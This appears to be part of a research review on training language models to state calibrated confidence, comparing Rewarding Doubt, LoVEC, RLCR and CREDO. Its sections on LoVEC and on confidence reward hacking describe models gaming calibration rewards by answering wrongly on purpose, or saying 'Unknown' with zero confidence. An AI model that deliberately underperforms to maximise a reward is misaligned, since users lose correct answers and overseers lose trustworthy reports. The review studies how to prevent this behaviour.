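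PPO-C, one of the two corrections to chatbot training described earlier, had nearly the opposite result on CommonsenseQA. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) reports that it lowered the ECE of a different Llama 3 8B model from 0.2075 before reinforcement learning to 0.0457, while the AUROC barely changed, from 0.5889 to 0.5835. PPO-C trains on general chatbot prompts without an answer key. It raises the reward for high confidence when a reward model scores the response above a running average. The adjustment is linear in the stated confidence, like the improper reward in the previous section, so it doesn't favor honest intermediate values. PPO-C transfers to CommonsenseQA far better than Rewarding Doubt does when judged by ECE alone, but its confidence scores are less useful for deciding which answers to check.

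Bani-Harouni and colleagues similarly argue that ECE alone is a poor guide to their result, and that the AUROC gain makes the confidence more useful. This is true for a reader who only wants to rank answers and check the least certain ones. But a reader who takes "40%" at face value would reject many answers that are probably right, which is the kind of mistake that calibration training was meant to prevent.

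A Brier score would have combined both effects, but the paper doesn't report one. For CommonsenseQA, the published figures allow a rough comparison. Miscalibration adds at least the square of the ECE, here 0.086, to the Brier score. The imaginary model that always states 63% would have a Brier score of about 0.21. To match it, the trained model would have to separate right from wrong answers well enough to account for more than a third of the variation in correctness, and an AUROC of 0.64 is too low for that. Always stating 63% would therefore have given a better Brier score on this dataset. On MedQA, the miscalibration penalty could be as small as 0.013, so either model could have the better score.

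Calibration carried over better to QAMPARI, where questions call for lists of answers. The model's answers were right far less often there than on the trivia questions, and it lowered its confidence accordingly. Its ECE of 0.1777 is less than half of what a constant confidence of 63% would give. So the model had learned more than a new average confidence, and could recognize to some extent that the questions were harder.

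The model's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones improved less, with AUROC on the lists rising by 0.057. The paper's two tables give different figures for the gain from training directly on QAMPARI, so this rise is 63% of that gain by the main table and 47% by the later one. When the same model gave only one answer to each QAMPARI question, its AUROC was 0.7240, compared with 0.5787 for the untrained model. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to come from the list format rather than the new questions.

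Bani-Harouni and colleagues write that the transferred model considerably outperforms the baselines on the lists, which is true of the untrained methods but not of the trained probe. The model's AUROC is only slightly higher than the probe's (0.6617 against 0.6481), and its ECE is worse (0.1777 against 0.1117).

The probe, which was trained on trivia, did much worse on new datasets. Its AUROC was 0.5374 on CommonsenseQA and 0.5513 on MedQA, little better than chance, and its ECE on CommonsenseQA was 0.4819. This fits the finding in *Not One Belief* that truth signals from a probe carry over poorly between datasets. The drop is also the best evidence in the Rewarding Doubt paper for training the model itself, because the probe nearly matched Rewarding Doubt on trivia but fell well behind it on both new datasets.

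The experiments don't show whether this transfer requires reinforcement learning, because they include no model that learned to write its confidence through supervised training, for instance on targets estimated from repeated samples. Such a model might have transferred equally well. The comparison is feasible, and *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) covers the supervised half. In that study, researchers used supervised training to improve the stated confidence of GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, with TriviaQA as one of three training sources, and tested the models on unseen medical, legal and misconception questions. The results aren't directly comparable with those in Rewarding Doubt because the models and test sets differ.

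The AUROC rose on every new test, including medical questions that have little in common with trivia, so some confidence awareness carried over. But the claim in the abstract of the March 2025 version, based on these transfer results, that the method "teaches a general confidence awareness" is too strong. The AUROC was between 0.64 and 0.67 on the two multiple-choice datasets and the lists, compared with 0.86 on trivia, and all the tests were short factual or multiple-choice questions. Part of the drop may be unavoidable, because a small model may have few internal signs of whether a medical answer is right. Training a second model directly on MedQA would have shown how much of the drop comes from the change of subject, but the paper makes that comparison only for QAMPARI.

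## Tests and extensions of the reward, May 2025 to September 2026

The Rewarding Doubt experiments used only short answers, and the reward trained only the confidence. Later researchers applied similar rewards to long texts and to the answers themselves, and one group tested Rewarding Doubt on a newer model.

### Rating every sentence of a long text

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVEC*, took up the logarithmic reward in May 2025, two months after the first version of Rewarding Doubt. Their model writes a paragraph and adds a confidence rating from 0 to 10 after each sentence. A second model checks each sentence against web search results and gives it a factuality score, f, on the same scale. With both numbers divided by ten, the core of the reward for a sentence is

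R = f log(c) + (1 − f) log(1 − c)

This is the Rewarding Doubt formula with room for sentences that are partly right. If f is 0.8, the best rating is 8.

One study trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the main model in Rewarding Doubt, on about 5,600 examples, first with supervised training and then with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO resembles PPO, but it samples several responses to each prompt and compares each response's reward with the group's average instead of a predicted reward.

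On fixed paragraphs about new topics, the model's ECE, adapted for graded scores, was 0.025. It was 0.152 after supervised training alone and 0.215 for LUQ, a leading method that samples several responses and measures how well they agree. LoVEC ranked sentences by factuality about as well as LUQ (rank correlations of 0.570 and 0.568) but was about 20 times faster.

In a comparison missing from the Rewarding Doubt paper, Zhang and colleagues also trained the same model with a squared-error reward, similar to the Brier score, which gave an ECE of 0.087, and with a linear reward, which gave 0.108. This is some evidence that the logarithmic rule's severity helps, though it comes from one model and one dataset. The code printed in their appendix raises the rescaled logarithmic reward to the power of 1.5, so the rule they used isn't exactly proper. For a sentence with a 70% chance of being right,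 the confidence that maximizes the expected reward is about 72%.

On TriviaQA, LoVEC had an AUROC of 0.69, well below Rewarding Doubt's 0.86, though the LoVEC paper describes the two as close. However, Rewarding Doubt had trained on 174,000 trivia examples and LoVEC on none.

Unlike Rewarding Doubt, LoVEC trains the sentences along with the ratings, so the model could learn to cheat by writing false sentences and rating them 0. A plainly false sentence rated 0 earns as much for its confidence as a true one rated 10, and the bonus for factuality is small. By the printed code, a sentence with a 70% chance of being entirely right earns about 28.6 on average with an honest rating, while a deliberately false one rated 0 earns 31.6. The model didn't exploit this. Average factuality was 0.72 before training and 0.73 after, and the researchers found no sign of reward hacking in the samples they read.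 This may be because training lasted only one pass through the data and penalized the model for drifting from its starting point.

### Training the answer and the confidence together

Correctness-only training, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), is the standard way to train reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. It rewards a lucky guess as much as a well-founded answer and penalizes a confident mistake no more than a hesitant one, so it does not discourage overconfidence. In July 2025, *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues) proposed joint training, in which a single run improves both the answer and the stated confidence.

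The logarithmic reward alone fails at this. An answer with a 70% chance of being right earns about −0.61 on average if the model reports 70% confidence. The model can earn the maximum reward, log(1) = 0, by deliberately answering wrongly and reporting zero confidence.

Damani and colleagues' method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), pays one point for a right answer and subtracts the Brier penalty:

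R = y − (c − y)²

A right answer given with confidence c receives a reward of 1 − (1 − c)², and a wrong one receives −c². If the model honestly reports its probability p of being right, its average reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This is positive whenever the answer has any chance of being right, so the model always gains on average by attempting such an answer.

The table gives the average reward for honest attempts under four rewards, without clipping.

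| Reward | Honest attempt, 70% chance of being right | Honest attempt, 30% chance | Deliberately wrong, zero confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic score alone | −0.61 | −0.61 | 0 |
| Brier penalty alone | −0.21 | −0.21 | 0 |
| One point if right, plus logarithmic score | 0.09 | −0.31 | 0 |
| One point if right, minus Brier penalty (RLCR) | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0 |

Adding a point for a right answer makes the logarithmic score safe on easy questions but not on hard ones. Damani and colleagues show that a large enough correctness reward works with any bounded proper scoring rule. No fixed reward is large enough for the unclipped logarithmic rule, because its penalty has no limit.

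The RLCR study trained Qwen2.5-7B on a modified version of HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. To create uncertainty, the researchers removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples. RLCR had an ECE of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for correctness-only training, and an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.50. Its accuracy was slightly lower, at 62.1% compared with 63.0%.

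On six other datasets, including TriviaQA and two sets of mathematics problems, the average ECE was 0.40 before training, 0.46 after correctness-only training and 0.21 after RLCR. A typical gap of 21 percentage points between confidence and accuracy is still large, and Damani and colleagues acknowledge that calibration error on new tasks is often high.

RLCR also prompts the model to analyze its uncertainty before it states its confidence. When the researchers dropped this analysis at test time, the ECE on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09, and responses were less than half as long. Adding the analysis to the correctness-only model lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

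Damani and colleagues warn that Rewarding Doubt and SaySelf, which reward only calibration, could lead larger models to answer wrongly on purpose. The warning applies to SaySelf but not to Rewarding Doubt, which settles the answer before the model states its confidence.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026; first posted in December 2025) derived similar rewards from the risk of error that a user will accept. A cautious user might want an answer only if it is at least 90% likely to be right. When the researchers put such a threshold in the prompt, the model's refusals barely changed with it. They then had the model state its confidence, counted the answer as withheld if that confidence was below the threshold, and averaged the reward over all thresholds.

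If every threshold is equally likely, the average equals RLCR's reward. If most users are either very tolerant or very strict, the average is a clipped logarithmic score plus a bonus for a right answer. At Rewarding Doubt's clipping limit of 0.001, that bonus would be log(999), or about 6.9. This is the smallest bonus that ensures an honest attempt never earns less than a deliberate mistake.

Wu and colleagues trained one version of a 4-billion-parameter model with each reward. On a 2024 mathematics competition, the RLCR version's confidence better separated correct answers from incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.955 against 0.894. However, the two versions also used different training algorithms, so the difference may not be due to the reward.

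### Confidence reward hacking in practice

Damani and colleagues had described the incentive to answer wrongly, but they hadn't shown a model learning to do this on practical datasets. Tan and colleagues showed it in July 2026. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, to answer and state its confidence in the same run. When rewarded only for correctness, the model solved 95% of the easy problems in BigMath, a mathematics dataset. When rewarded only with the logarithmic score, it solved 0.01% of them. With either the logarithmic or the Brier score alone, accuracy was no higher than 0.03% on any of the four datasets. By the end of training, the model could respond to a question with "Unknown" and a confidence of 0.

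Adding one point for a right answer helped on some datasets. With the logarithmic score, however, an honest attempt still scores better than giving up only when the chance of being right is above about 65%, so the model has a reason to give up on hard questions. On the version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, accuracy fell from 63% to 20% on easy questions and from 21% to 2% on hard ones. It fell to almost zero on DeepMath, a harder mathematics dataset, but by only one percentage point on ordinary HotpotQA. A flawed reward therefore doesn't always lead to reward hacking, and Tan and colleagues do not establish when it will.

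They also set out conditions for a safe reward. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer at confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one.

- Higher confidence must raise f and lower g.
- The reward must be proper.
- A model that reports honestly must earn more on average when its answer is more likely to be right.

The logarithmic score meets all of these conditions except the last. Under a proper reward, the expected reward for reporting honest confidence rises with the chance of being right at a rate of f(c) − g(c), the reward for a right answer minus the reward for a wrong one. This difference is smallest at zero confidence, so the condition holds if a right answer gets at least as much reward as a wrong one there. RLCR just passes, since both rewards are 0. The logarithmic score fails because it gives 0 for a wrong answer and minus infinity for a right one.

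Clipping alone doesn't make the logarithmic score safe, because a right answer at the lowest confidence still scores lower than a wrong one at the same confidence, but it lets a finite reward for correctness make up the difference. Tan and colleagues gave one point for a right answer and divided the logarithmic score by log(202), about 5.3. This combination is safe for probabilities above 1/203, and clipping the confidence at that value would remove the remaining incentive to answer wrongly. Even without clipping, the model's accuracy stayed close to that of a model trained only on correctness on all four datasets.

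Meeting the conditions removes the incentive to fail on purpose, but training can still result in poor accuracy for other reasons. A model trained with one such reward, a hybrid of the Brier and logarithmic rules, solved 33% of the easy DeepMath problems, compared with 53% for a model rewarded only for correctness.

None of this refutes the Rewarding Doubt results, because that method fixes the answer first and its reward can't favor a wrong one. But to train the answer and the confidence together, developers would need to add a large enough correctness reward or choose a different scoring rule.

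### Rewarding Doubt as a second stage

Developers can avoid the problem by training for accuracy first and adding Rewarding Doubt afterwards. Wang and colleagues tested this order in September 2026 by training Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems for correctness only, then using Rewarding Doubt to train its confidence. They used the newer training framework DAPO instead of PPO, so this was not an exact replication.

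They also tried a supervised warm-up, described below. The table gives averages over eight mathematics benchmarks and eight non-mathematics benchmarks, such as trivia and reading comprehension.

| Training | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other tasks | AUROC, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.3152 | 0.7316 | 0.5152 | 0.6419 |
| RLCR | 0.1446 | 0.8236 | 0.3117 | 0.6938 |
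| Rewarding Doubt as second stage | 0.1694 | 0.8105 | 0.2398 | 0.6988 |
| Warm-up only | 0.1423 | 0.7993 | 0.2549 | 0.6120 |
| Warm-up and RLCR | 0.0859 | 0.8632 | 0.1820 | 0.7131 |
| Warm-up and Rewarding Doubt | 0.1428 | 0.8699 | 0.1889 | 0.7393 |

Without the warm-up, Rewarding Doubt had about half the ECE of correctness-only training, on mathematics and on other tasks. RLCR was slightly better calibrated on mathematics, but Rewarding Doubt was clearly better calibrated on other tasks. Their accuracy was almost the same (65.6% against 65.3% on mathematics, and 43.7% against 44.0% on other tasks), so joint training had no advantage in accuracy. This is good evidence that Rewarding Doubt works beyond the small chat models and trivia questions of the original experiments, although an ECE of 0.24 on unfamiliar tasks is still poor.

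Wang and colleagues trace much of the remaining error to the confidence scores that models write before this training begins. They sampled ten responses per question from Qwen3-8B and two other models. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a confidence below 50%, and confidence was high even when the answers were wrong.

As their proof implied, training can do little to reinforce confidence values that a model rarely writes. If a model writes "30%" in one response out of a thousand, less than 1% of groups of eight responses will include that number, so training can rarely reward it. The effect was still visible after RLCR training, when accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics benchmark than on an easier one but average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

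The warm-up, called CalibSFT, teaches the model to use the whole confidence scale before reinforcement learning starts. For each question, Wang and colleagues sampled 50 responses and measured how many were right. The target confidence for a response is halfway between that success rate and the response's own result, which is 100% if right and 0% if wrong. On a question that the model gets right 60% of the time, right responses have a target of 80% and wrong ones 30%, so the average target across all responses is 60%. The researchers then selected equal numbers of responses for each target value, so that low targets were as common as high ones. The model learned confidence from all the responses but learned reasoning only from the right ones, so that it wouldn't imitate its own mistakes.

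With the warm-up, Rewarding Doubt's AUROC rose by 0.06 on mathematics and 0.04 on other tasks, and its accuracy rose by about two percentage points on both. However, the warm-up requires developers to estimate confidence targets by repeated sampling, which Rewarding Doubt had avoided.

These results also help answer whether transfer to new tasks requires reinforcement learning, which the original experiments left open. The supervised warm-up alone improved calibration on new tasks, but AUROC there fell to 0.61, from 0.66 for the untrained model. Adding Rewarding Doubt raised it to 0.74, so the model became better at telling right answers from wrong ones on these tasks only after reinforcement learning.

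### Replacing the written number

Also in September 2026, *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) argued that the main obstacle is writing the confidence as text, and that no change to the reward can remove this obstacle.

Part of their argument is that a model picks each word by sampling from its probabilities, so it may write different numbers for the same answer. Suppose the right report is 70%, and the model writes 60% half the time and 80% the other half. Its average is correct, but its expected Brier penalty is 0.01 higher than if it always wrote 70%. It can avoid this extra penalty by always writing the same number after a given response. The trained models they examined used only a handful of numbers, and right and wrong answers often shared the same one.

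The rest of the argument is that if the model writes "80%" after a wrong answer, a low reward makes "80%" less likely but doesn't show which number would have been better. If the confidence were a continuous quantity inside the model, the training program could calculate directly which way to move it and how strongly.

Their method, CREDO, replaces the number with two special tokens, one for high confidence and one for low. The confidence is the probability of the "high" token divided by the combined probability of both. CREDO uses squared error to train this value towards a mix of the answer's result and the model's success rate on the question. The model also learns more from answers whose results differ most from its stated confidence.

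Fan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B three times with each method. On mathematics, CREDO's average ECE was 0.103 and its AUROC 0.933, compared with 0.159 and 0.831 for RLCR. CREDO was also more accurate (75.2% against 68.2%). On programming problems, its ECE was only slightly lower, at 0.064 against 0.075.

Some of their other tests support the claim that sampling loses information. For a model trained only for correctness, they replaced the written number with an average over the digits the model might have written. This raised the AUROC on mathematics from 0.775 to 0.864 without retraining, but the ECE barely changed.

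Changing how the program reads the confidence was not enough by itself. A version of CREDO that kept the two tokens but trained them only through a reward had an ECE of 0.262 on mathematics, compared with 0.094 for the full method in the same single-run test. A small separate predictor attached to a correctness-only model did nearly as well as CREDO on mathematics, with an ECE of 0.106, but was much worse on programming. Its mathematics result resembles the original trivia results, where a trained probe was a strong competitor to Rewarding Doubt.

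Fan and colleagues list Rewarding Doubt among the methods with this weakness but didn't test that method. They compared CREDO with the untrained model, correctness-only training, RLCR and DCPO, a joint method that scores the answer and the confidence separately. Other evidence suggests that confidence written as numbers doesn't have to collapse to a few values. Rewarding Doubt's ratings covered a wide range on trivia, and Wang and colleagues' warm-up spread out the confidence of several methods that write it as text.

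As with trained probes, users see CREDO's numerical confidence only if a developer displays it, because the model's text contains only a marker for high or low confidence.
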